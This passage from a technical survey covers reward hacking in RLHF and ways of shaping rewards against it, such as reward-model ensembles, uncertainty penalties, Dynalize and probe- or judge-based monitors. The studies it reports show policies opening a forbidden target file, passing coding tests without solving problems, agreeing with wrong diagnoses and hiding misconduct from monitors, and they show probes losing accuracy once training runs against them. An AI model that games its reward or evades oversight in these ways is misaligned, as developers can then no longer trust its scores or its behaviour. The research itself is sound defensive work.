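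λ > (difference in means) / (difference in variances) = 1 / 5.48 = 0.18

so a λ of 0.1 would still leave the exploit ahead. The minimum has no weight to tune, but one overly harsh model can decide the reward.

Both formulas need scores that are comparable across models, because a model whose arbitrary constant for this prompt is unusually low would supply the minimum every time and distort the variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the reward model's training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero. Developers whose reward models are already trained can instead use centred rewards, with the same reference response for every model.

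A single formula links these rules to the KL penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the pessimistic reward

−β · log( average of e^(−rᵢ/β) )

where β is the KL coefficient. When β is large compared with the spread of scores, this is approximately r̄ − variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). It approaches the plain mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. With β = 1 it gives the ordinary response 1.99 and the exploit 1.54. The variance penalty is much harsher on the exploit because over half of the variance comes from the single score of 7, whereas the full formula depends mostly on the low scores. At the small values of β common in RLHF, the approximation breaks down unless the models nearly agree, and the full formula is close to the minimum.

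### Results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts with different random seeds, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they also swapped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

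With best-of-n sampling and 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones (70% in the paper's abstract). With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum score or penalising variance showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 samples, the most the team could test.

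Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss in gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a β of 0.2, which lowered the gold score.

Some of the improvement comes from averaging alone, which cancels accidental errors. In the PPO runs with noisy labels, policies trained on the average of five 7-million-parameter proxies beat single-proxy policies in only 50.8% of comparisons by gold score, and adding the variance penalty raised this to 59.0%. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the figures were 56.2% and 63.1%. In the 44-million-parameter runs, the variance between proxies grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the average, but by only 20% with the penalty. This suggests that, without the penalty, PPO exploited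 scores on which the proxies disagreed.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

The proxies in each of these ensembles started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested whether this made the proxies too similar. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. Their preference data came from people, not from a gold model.

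The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their accuracy didn't reveal how often they would disagree about which output was best. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and only 26% of the time if they didn't.

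The table gives win rates over the SFT model when the 3-billion-parameter models select responses. A larger reward model is the evaluator, and the ensembles simply average their members' scores.

| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The gap was wider under PPO with the smallest reward models. On the helpfulness task, halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the evaluator's score from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for an ensemble of pretraining seeds. Even the most diverse ensemble therefore allowed some reward hacking.

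Penalising disagreement added little here. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gave the last ensemble 0.64 at the lower β, worse than the plain average. Across the experiments, the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. Coste and colleagues, however, found a clear benefit from the penalty with PPO. One possible reason for the difference is that random label errors don't consistently favour any feature, so proxies trained on them are less likely to make the same mistakes. Human preferences for length or formatting are consistent, so every model can learn them.

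The ensembles probably looked safer than they were because Eisenstein and colleagues trained the evaluator on the same comparisons. They found more reward hacking when they used a PaLM 2 language model as the judge instead.

### When every model likes the exploit

Suppose each model's score is the true value of a response, plus an error s that all the models share, plus an error eᵢ of its own:

rᵢ = true value + s + eᵢ

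Averaging more models shrinks the contribution of their individual errors but leaves the shared error s unchanged. The variance between models depends only on the individual errors, so the shared error adds nothing to the penalty, however large it is.

If the five scores for the exploit in the earlier example were 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8, their mean would still be 3.0, but their variance would be 0.02, the same as for the ordinary response. The penalty would subtract 0.01 points from both, and the exploit would keep its one-point lead at every λ. Its minimum score would also be higher, at 2.8 against 1.8.

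Eisenstein and colleagues found five such shared errors in policies trained with PPO. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its five members. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. These runs used the plain average of the members' scores. Two members rewarded lists less than the others did, so a penalty for disagreement might have reduced the lists somewhat. It might have had less effect on the other habits, which all the members rewarded.

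The models give such responses similar scores partly because they extrapolate in the same way, for example from slightly longer answers to much longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when two responses are hard to rank, but can underestimate it for responses very different from the training data. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and measures how much the score varies, may have the same weakness.

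Sample answers from Coste and colleagues illustrate which errors a penalty can reduce. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other about 70 miles east of the city. It is about 14 miles south of the centre. Reward models that lack the correct distance have no basis for scoring a confidently stated wrong one differently from each other, so this is one of the errors that evaluators cannot detect.

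Developers can check for shared errors before training by scoring known exploits with the ensemble and comparing the variance of those scores with that of good responses to the same prompts. If the exploits have a higher mean score but no higher variance, no value of λ will correct the ranking.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the memory and scoring time of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by putting three output layers on one shared 1.3-billion-parameter network. This ensemble reduced overoptimisation compared with PPO on a single reward model, but models that share nearly all their parameters are likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ones that differed only in their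 output layers. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that modify them.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses five such sets of matrices and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the mean score. The method, UP-RLHF, trains only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. An ordinary LoRA ensemble was too uniform, so UP-RLHF adds a training term that pushes the matrices to differ.

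On Reddit summaries, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and four random seeds, training on the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimisation, and adding the penalty eliminated it. UP-RLHF also reached a higher gold score than ordinary RLHF at a lower KL divergence, so it did more than slow the policy's drift from its starting point. The evidence on general questions is weaker because the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to check.

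Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, need only one reward model. Let e be the list of numbers that the model computes for a response just before its output layer. Their uncertainty estimate is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b is a constant and M is a matrix that adds up e eᵀ over all the training responses, plus a small constant on its diagonal. U is large when e points in a direction that the training data rarely covered. With two dimensions and values of 1,000 and 10 on the diagonal of M, a response along the well-covered direction has an uncertainty of 0.03b, and one of the same size along the other has 0.32b. Unlike disagreement between models, this measure grows with distance from the training data.

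In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less reliably, especially on summaries. But M contains no preference labels, so if raters consistently approved wrong answers that looked like the rest of the training data, U would stay low for them.

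Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, doesn't subtract U from each response's score. It considers all the output layers that are plausible given the data, and optimises the policy against the one that gives its responses the smallest average advantage over a set of reference responses. The solution is a shaped reward:

r(x, y) − b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

g is the average of e over the policy's responses minus its average over the reference responses. If half of the policy's responses are unusual in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the differences cancel in g, though a penalty on each response would apply to both halves. AdvPO therefore mainly penalises drift that many responses share, such as a shift towards lists.

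GPT-4 and human labellers preferred AdvPO's summaries in 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, and preferred PPO's in 18%. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, AdvPO won 31% of comparisons and lost 20%, with the rest tied. Much of the gain on summaries came from the good reference responses. Against a version of PPO that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39%.

Other methods estimate uncertainty from different sources. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises distance from the SFT model's responses instead of from the preference data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several methods that ask a language model how confident it is. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales the reward down when the ensemble members or the human annotators disagree.

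### Changing the reward model instead

All these penalties are reward shaping, because they act on the scores of reward models that are already trained. Weight averaging instead changes the reward model itself. In WARM, Ramé and colleagues (2024) train several reward models under different conditions and average their parameters into one model, which takes no more memory or time to run than any one of them. Averaging the weights gives exactly the average of the models' scores when they differ only in a linear output layer on shared features, but only approximately that average when whole networks are averaged.

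Averaging dilutes an error that only one member has but keeps an error they all share. Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM covers only models that differ in fine-tuning, which are the less diverse kind. WARM also produces a single score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. These limits may help explain why WARM slowed reward hacking in the comparison by Fu and colleagues but still declined in the second epoch.

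Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into the reward model during training. Their score is a sum over K hidden factors:

r(x, y) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

θ measures how strongly each factor is present in a response, and Φ is the value of that factor across all responses. The model learns a probability distribution for each θ and Φ instead of a single number. The spread of θ represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the spread of Φ represents the model's uncertainty about what they value. None of these quantities can be negative, and the training objective pulls most of them towards zero, so that only a few factors explain each score.

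Duan and colleagues report that this substantially reduces overoptimisation, and they expect the pull towards zero to remove shortcuts such as length. The pull should work best on shortcuts that add little to the model's predictions. If length predicts the raters' choices well throughout the data, the model will probably keep it as a factor. Developers could also add reward shaping to the changed model by sampling several values of θ and Φ for each response and subtracting a penalty for the spread of the resulting scores.

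### Charging for novelty

Reward models disagree about unfamiliar responses, and some unfamiliar responses are unusually good. Suppose the policy produces an original, better answer, and the five models score it 5.5, 1.0, 3.0, 1.5 and 4.0. The mean is 3.0 and the variance is 2.7. With λ = 0.5, its shaped reward is 1.65, so the policy learns to prefer the ordinary response, whose shaped reward is 1.99. Using the minimum score instead also wrongly favours the ordinary response, by 1.8 to 1.0.

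A λ of 0.25 would rank all three responses correctly, with 2.33 for the original answer, 2.00 for the ordinary one and 1.63 for the first exploit. This works only because the models' scores vary more for the exploit than for the original answer. If the scores for both had the same mean and variance, no λ could separate them.

Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this drawback in their runs. The penalty lowered the proxy reward while raising the gold score, and they suggest it discouraged the policy from producing unfamiliar outputs, whether good or bad. They also warn that it may be too conservative about high-quality answers that differ only slightly from the training data.

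More human judgements can show whether an uncertain high score is deserved, which the penalty can't do. Zhang and colleagues propose using uncertainty estimates to choose which data to collect. A developer could send raters the responses whose scores have a high mean and a high variance, then retrain the reward models on the new comparisons. If the raters prefer the original answer, the models' scores for it should converge on a high value, and the penalty will shrink.

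## Penalising behaviour discovered during training

Penalising disagreement between reward models misses any error they all share. But training makes the behaviour they overrate more common in the policy's responses, so developers can penalise each bad behaviour as it appears during a run. A run produces far more text than people can read, so developers need a language model or a classifier to detect these behaviours, and the penalties can work no better than that detector.

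### How Dynalize updates its penalties

In Dynalize, the method of Baldo and colleagues, the reward model still defines quality, and a changing list of penalties corrects it. The team trains with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each step uses 32 prompts with 16 responses each, or 512 responses in all. The list changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, the software samples 32 responses from the previous batch, two from each of 16 groups. It labels each one by whether it scored above or below its group's average.
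2. A large language model, the proposer, reads the responses, their scores and the current penalties. If higher-scoring responses in at least two groups share a flaw, it writes a short description of that flaw. It may also propose nothing.
3. A language model compares the proposal with the current penalties and rejects it if one of them already covers the flaw. At most one new penalty joins the list.
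4. From the next batch on, a smaller and faster model, the judge, checks every response against all the penalties on the list.
5. The software removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

The proposer works in the background, so training doesn't stop to wait for it. The reward is

shaped reward = r(x, y) − 0.5 · Σ hⱼ(x, y)

The sum runs over the penalties on the list, and hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds flaw j in the response and 0 otherwise. A response that triggers three penalties loses 1.5 points.

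Baldo and colleagues apply the same half-point penalty to every flaw rather than estimating how much each one inflates the reward model's score, so a flaw that adds more than half a point can continue to spread.

The penalty also works only while some replies still avoid the habit. If all 16 replies to a prompt open with "Okay", the penalty lowers every reward equally and GRPO's advantages don't change.

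### Results in counselling and fiction

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks. For counselling, the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the independent measure was MindEval, a benchmark of simulated conversations scored from 1 to 6. For fiction, the reward model was trained on human preferences between stories, and the independent measure was a creative-writing benchmark scored out of 100.

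| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Proxy reward, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Fiction, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Fiction, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, Dynalize ended with a lower proxy reward and a higher benchmark score. Its best checkpoints were also better, whereas the saturating transforms that Fu and colleagues tested produced best checkpoints about as good as those from unshaped training. This suggests that Dynalize both raised the peak benchmark score and delayed its decline, though the counselling comparison used a single run of each method.

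GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations, so it could have favoured policies that had learnt its preferences. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models judge the same conversations, but the stories had no second judge. Dynalize's late advantage in the conversations was 0.46 and 0.64 points with the other two judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2.

Half of the late advantage in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural language and the absence of repeated phrases and templates. The average score on that criterion was 3.66 with Dynalize and 2.52 without it. Scores for clinical accuracy and competence differed much less, at 3.73 with Dynalize and 3.54 without it. The penalties seem to have removed mannerisms more than they improved clinical judgement.

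In one test conversation, a client said irritation had "kinda" taken over. The policy trained on the reward model alone opened with "Okay", retold the client's week and offered three exercises for a family brunch that morning. The Dynalize policy asked what the client had done, said or felt as the irritation built up.

### What the proposer found

The proposer wrote 20 penalties in the counselling run and 15 in the fiction run. Some targeted superficial habits, such as using filler openings or too many dashes. Others targeted content, such as telling clients what they had realised before they said so, or writing sceptical characters who change their minds at once.

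Under Dynalize, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose as it had without penalties until a penalty covering that opening took effect. Common habits usually became rarer without disappearing, so their penalties stayed on the list. Less common habits often vanished within a few steps and lost their penalties, but they could return. In the fiction run, the proposer added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

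By the end of training on the reward model alone, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 flaws. The average reply had more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence than these counts, because the same judge applied the penalties and counted the flaws, so the counts would miss any habit that the judge fails to detect.

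Habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. When the fiction policy was trained on the reward model alone, the share of its private reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Penalties on final responses might not affect such a habit.

The check for duplicates missed some overlapping penalties. Five of the 20 counselling penalties are for explaining too much, with titles such as "Unprompted psychoeducation mini-lecture" and "Over-explaining technique rationale". If all five were on the list together, a reply that explained how a breathing exercise works could lose 2.5 points for essentially one flaw. For comparison, the two runs' average proxy rewards differed by only 0.08 points at the end. Developers using this method should read the whole list from time to time and merge penalties that overlap.

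### What it can miss

Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the proposer can describe a behaviour only after it appears in the policy's responses. The behaviour must also be fairly common. If 10% of responses show a flaw and it is equally likely in every group, a sample of 32 contains it in at least two groups 84% of the time. At 5% the figure is 47%, and at 1% it is 4%. The proposer reads about 40 samples in a run of 200 steps, so it may get several chances to find the flaw, but it still has to recognise it. These odds are adequate for finding mannerisms but much less reassuring for rare responses that could seriously harm someone.

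The proposer can detect that replies have become repetitive, but without sources or known answers it is likely to miss errors that evaluators cannot detect.

Each experiment covered a single task with similar prompts. Baldo and colleagues expect training on many kinds of task at once to produce more complex exploits that are harder to detect. The judge also has to read every response, which adds computation to training even though the proposer runs separately.

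They did test a more realistic setting, in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input included the earlier replies, so it could in principle give repetition a lower score. Training on the reward model alone still led to hacking, including some of the same behaviours, while benchmark scores again stayed high with Dynalize.

### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

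A list of discovered flaws could also help repair the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new comparisons from the counselling run and added them to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and scored highly under the original reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They then trained a new reward model on the enlarged set.

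A policy trained on the new reward model alone still began to hack it. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Most of the flaws the proposer found were not in the first set. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict the hacking, as it was 78.6% for the new model and 78.5% for the old one. Dynalize again did better than the reward model alone.

The team did one round of retraining, and their method of choosing preferred responses may have limited how much it corrected. These responses had to score highly under the original model, so the new comparisons could teach its successor to overrate the same things, apart from the 20 listed flaws. Human judgements of the same responses might have corrected more. Still, the result is a reason to keep looking for new flaws after repairing the old ones.

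### Searching for exploits before the main run

Dynalize responds only after the policy finds an exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train a separate policy, the Hacker, to search for exploits. A classifier, the Auditor, learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers using the reward model's activations just before the output layer. The Hacker earns more reward when the Auditor accepts its responses. As the Hacker improves, the Auditor trains on harder examples.

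Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so the team needs a way to choose examples of exploitation. They give each response a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the response people preferred, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the reward model's activations for the Hacker's response and the preferred response differ from those for the rejected response in the same direction, with 1 meaning the directions are identical. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, then G is 2. The suspicion score is then 0.2 if C is 0.9 and 1.6 if C is 0.2.

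In the main run, the Auditor's estimate A of the probability that a response is genuine scales the proxy reward:

shaped reward = r(x, y) · A^γ

On a test set of high-scoring responses, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with the average A would keep 79% of its reward, and an exploit with the average A would keep 4%. Like the length penalty that divides the reward, this penalty is safe only when scores are positive.

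Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, length and coding. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up correct answers when the user disagreed, and the test-gaming column counts programs that exploited visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Average tokens | Gaming tests | Passing held-out tests |
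|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on exploits | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of hacking while keeping nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helped less. Beigi and colleagues explain that the policy can eventually get around a one-time repair, while the Auditor checks every response throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor before the main run, so it is also a one-time repair. They argue that training the Auditor against the Hacker made it robust enough, but confirming this would require a much longer run.

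The penalty strength, γ, also needs tuning. A value of 2 worked best for sycophancy and length, and 3 for coding. Higher values reduced hacking further but took too much reward from genuine answers. At the best settings, the Auditor misjudged about 4% to 7% of genuine answers and 5% to 9% of exploits.

An Auditor trained on one flaw sometimes helped reduce another. Training it on length alone cut sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1% in the main run. But when it was trained on coding and tested on either of the other two tasks, or the reverse, it often recognised exploits only slightly better than chance. So a team that has searched for exploits in conversation shouldn't assume that its search also covers code.

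### Removing the exploited part of the reward afterwards

*IR³* begins after an RLHF run has finished, and it doesn't need access to the reward model. It relies on the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

Responses that RLHF made much more likely must have had a high reward. To estimate that reward, the method trains a network to score one response from the trained policy above four from the reference policy. In tests with five known reward models, the estimates agreed with the originals on 84% to 88% of response pairs.

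A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations with a few features from a large dictionary, then divides the estimated score among those features. Developers supply roughly 100 to 500 hacked responses. A feature counts as exploited if its average contribution to the scores of these responses is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. In a test on length bias, this method identified 22 features, covering verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

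The estimated reward is now the sum of a clean part and an exploited part, and the main shaping strategy subtracts the exploited part:

shaped reward = R_clean − η · R_hack

Suppose a padded answer has a clean part of 2 and an exploited part of 3, while a concise one has 2.5 and 0.2. The padded answer leads by 5 to 2.7 on the full estimate. The concise answer leads by 2.5 to 2 with η = 0, which ignores the exploited part, and by 2.4 to 0.5 with η = 0.5. Developers then continue training the policy on the shaped reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the model they are repairing.

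| Method | Gold score | Win rate at matched length | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy reward | 3.52 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 3.78 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Ignoring the exploited part | 4.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Subtracting the exploited part | 4.38 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |

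The columns come from separate tests of overoptimisation, length bias and excessive caution. Ignoring the exploited features produced about 80% of the improvement in gold score, and penalising them added the rest. General capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

The labelled examples give *IR³* an advantage over the KL penalty in the table, but they require somebody to know already what hacking looks like in that domain. A flaw that nobody has labelled stays in the clean part of the reward, and further training can amplify it. The team also has to carry out the flawed run before the repair can begin.

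### Penalties from the policy's own activations

Some researchers look for hacking in the policy's activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Countdown, an arithmetic game where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The 9-billion-parameter model reads the numbers from a file and is given only a range that contains the target. A second file holds the exact target, but the instructions forbid opening it.

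The reward comes from the task, so this experiment doesn't test a learned preference model. A correct solution on attempt n earns 0.8 + 0.2/n, which is 1 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second, and failure earns nothing. The policy can earn the maximum by opening the forbidden file or by learning that the target is always the lowest number in the range, which the prompt doesn't mention. Fel and colleagues count the second route as honest, so "honest" here means only that the model didn't open the file.

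They find a direction in the policy's activations that separates forbidden actions from permitted ones, and record the strongest reading along that direction during each attempt. The shaped reward is

shaped reward = r − λ · s

where s is the attempt's reading, standardised within its group of 32. With the full weight of λ = 0.4, an attempt one standard deviation above the group's average loses 0.4 points and one that is equally far below gains 0.4. A first-attempt solution that used the file might then earn 0.6, while an honest solution on the second attempt earns 1.3.

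When the task rewards in a group are nearly equal, the method shrinks λ in proportion to their spread. This prevents GRPO from enlarging a trivial extra reward when nothing else distinguishes the responses. But the penalty also vanishes if all 32 attempts open the file and succeed immediately, so it has to take effect before every attempt uses the exploit.

In this experiment, the penalty took effect in time. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. Penalising a random direction in the activations made no difference. When the penalty used the real direction, the policy almost stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and its honest solve rate reached 96% to 98% by the end. These figures are averages over three runs. Removing the offending attempts from the training batch, without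 a penalty, worked in only one of three runs.

The penalty therefore did not visibly reduce performance on this task. The policy also behaved well on chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, though the team had not trained it on them. The original model opened that file in 30% of games and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file 99% of the time. After shaped training, it did so at most 0.4% of the time and solved between 48% and 71% of games honestly.

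In a harmlessness experiment in the same paper, however, training reduced harmful compliance almost to zero but raised refusals of safe requests from 2% to between 14% and 20%. The reward in this experiment came entirely from the reading of the activations, apart from a separate penalty to keep the policy close to the original model.

### What the probe could still read

Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable, so Fel and colleagues tested it again after the Countdown runs. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 98% before training. When they used the probe's reading only as part of the reward, accuracy was still 87% to 90% after 150 updates. When they also let the training algorithm adjust the activations directly to lower the reading, accuracy fell to 57%, close to guessing. Both versions had stopped the policy from opening the file, so they could not have detected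 this difference from its behaviour alone.

A new probe trained on the updated activations reached 97% or 98% in every case. The activations still contained the information, but the old probe no longer detected it well. Developers who use such a penalty should therefore treat the probe's output only as a reward, and keep labelled examples for testing and refitting the probe.

Penalising individual responses also fails when no single response shows the flaw. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a model with DPO on comparisons, fewer than 1% of which looked sycophantic, and the model still became more sycophantic. Reward shaping reduced this no more efficiently than a lower learning rate, which also loses some useful learning. A penalty on how strongly the model's preferences depended on the sycophancy direction worked much better, but it acts inside the model during the update,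 so it is not reward shaping.

### When classifier penalties fail

Classifier penalties have worked less well in other tests than in Countdown. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on three tasks whose rewards had loopholes. The model could pass the coding task without solving the problem, earn partial credit in medical chat for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and raise its score in biography writing by adding invented facts.

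Simple penalties based on a probe or a judge model mostly failed on the coding task. With each type of penalty, most of the ten runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that penalising misconduct a monitor detects in a model's reasoning can lead the model to hide it rather than stop.

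To test whether the detectors were simply too inaccurate, the team built artificial ones that took the correct verdict and sometimes reversed it at random. Artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. The policy can learn a real detector's mistakes because they tend to repeat, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

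Even an imperfect detector can work if its errors are random. A correct program earned 3 points, running without errors earned another 0.5, and a flagged program lost 3. If the detector is right 90% of the time, hacking earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest attempts, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earn 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. By the same arithmetic, honest attempts earn more than hacking only if the detector is right more than 82.5% of the time. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, that threshold would fall to 75%.

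Easier problems reduced hacking in the experiments. Without a penalty, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Developers who can't improve their detector could therefore try including more problems that the policy can already solve.

The strength of the penalty was hard to set. Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking, but when the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and weighted at twice the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers. Discarding the responses that a probe flagged, instead of penalising them, kept the probe reliable but still allowed some hacking.

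Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks, using more sensitive detectors, easier problems and a stronger judge model. In medical chat, the improved judge penalty lowered the hacking rate by 23.2 percentage points compared with no penalty, without reducing performance. The improved probe method lowered it by 22.4 points, with a small loss in performance. For biographies, the judge penalty lowered hacking by 86.2 points and the probe method by only 9. Across all the experiments, no method eliminated hacking without affecting performance.

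A detector's accuracy before training predicted these results poorly. Four judge models did about equally well on a fixed test set, but the more capable ones tended to stay accurate for longer once a policy trained against them. Probes trained on hacked responses from earlier runs of the same task also worked well, though collecting those responses requires some failed runs. Training on examples from the same task can't fully explain the success on Countdown, where a direction derived from unrelated software tasks also worked.

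Keeping a second judge out of training gives less protection than one might expect. In three of the coding runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge that supplied the penalty, and by 30% to 34% on the same responses for three other judges that the policy had never trained against. Wong and colleagues could check the results without a judge by closing the loophole and counting how many problems the trained model still solved.

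## Combining terms and counting the cost to the intended objective

Few training runs rely on a single shaping term. A team might pass the reward model's score through a sigmoid, subtract penalties for length and sycophancy, and add a KL penalty. It may also use separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Most teams combine these terms in a weighted sum, so a gain on one term can offset a loss on another. The policy can then earn a high total by doing very well on whichever term is easiest to raise and badly on the rest.

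### Rewarding responses that are good on every property

Wang and colleagues give an example with two properties, A and B, each with its own reward model and reference response. A balanced response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property. A lopsided one has a 45% chance on A and a 99% chance on B.

| Response | Chance on A | Chance on B | Sum of raw scores | Sum of sigmoids | Sum of log-sigmoids |
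|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 1.80 | −0.21 |
| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 1.44 | −0.81 |

A centred Bradley-Terry score is the logarithm of the odds of winning, so adding scores multiplies the odds. The balanced response has odds of 9 to 1 on both properties, and 9 × 9 = 81. The lopsided one has odds of 9 to 11 and 99 to 1, which also multiply to 81, so the two responses get the same raw sum. Adding log-sigmoid rewards instead multiplies the probabilities of winning, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.4455 for the lopsided one. With β = 1, training raises the balanced response's probability relative to the lopsided one's by a factor of 1.8. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 395.

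The product is the probability that a response is good on both properties. A sum of plain sigmoids also favours the balanced response here, but it doesn't represent that probability. It also penalises very bad results only mildly, as PAR does with a single reward.

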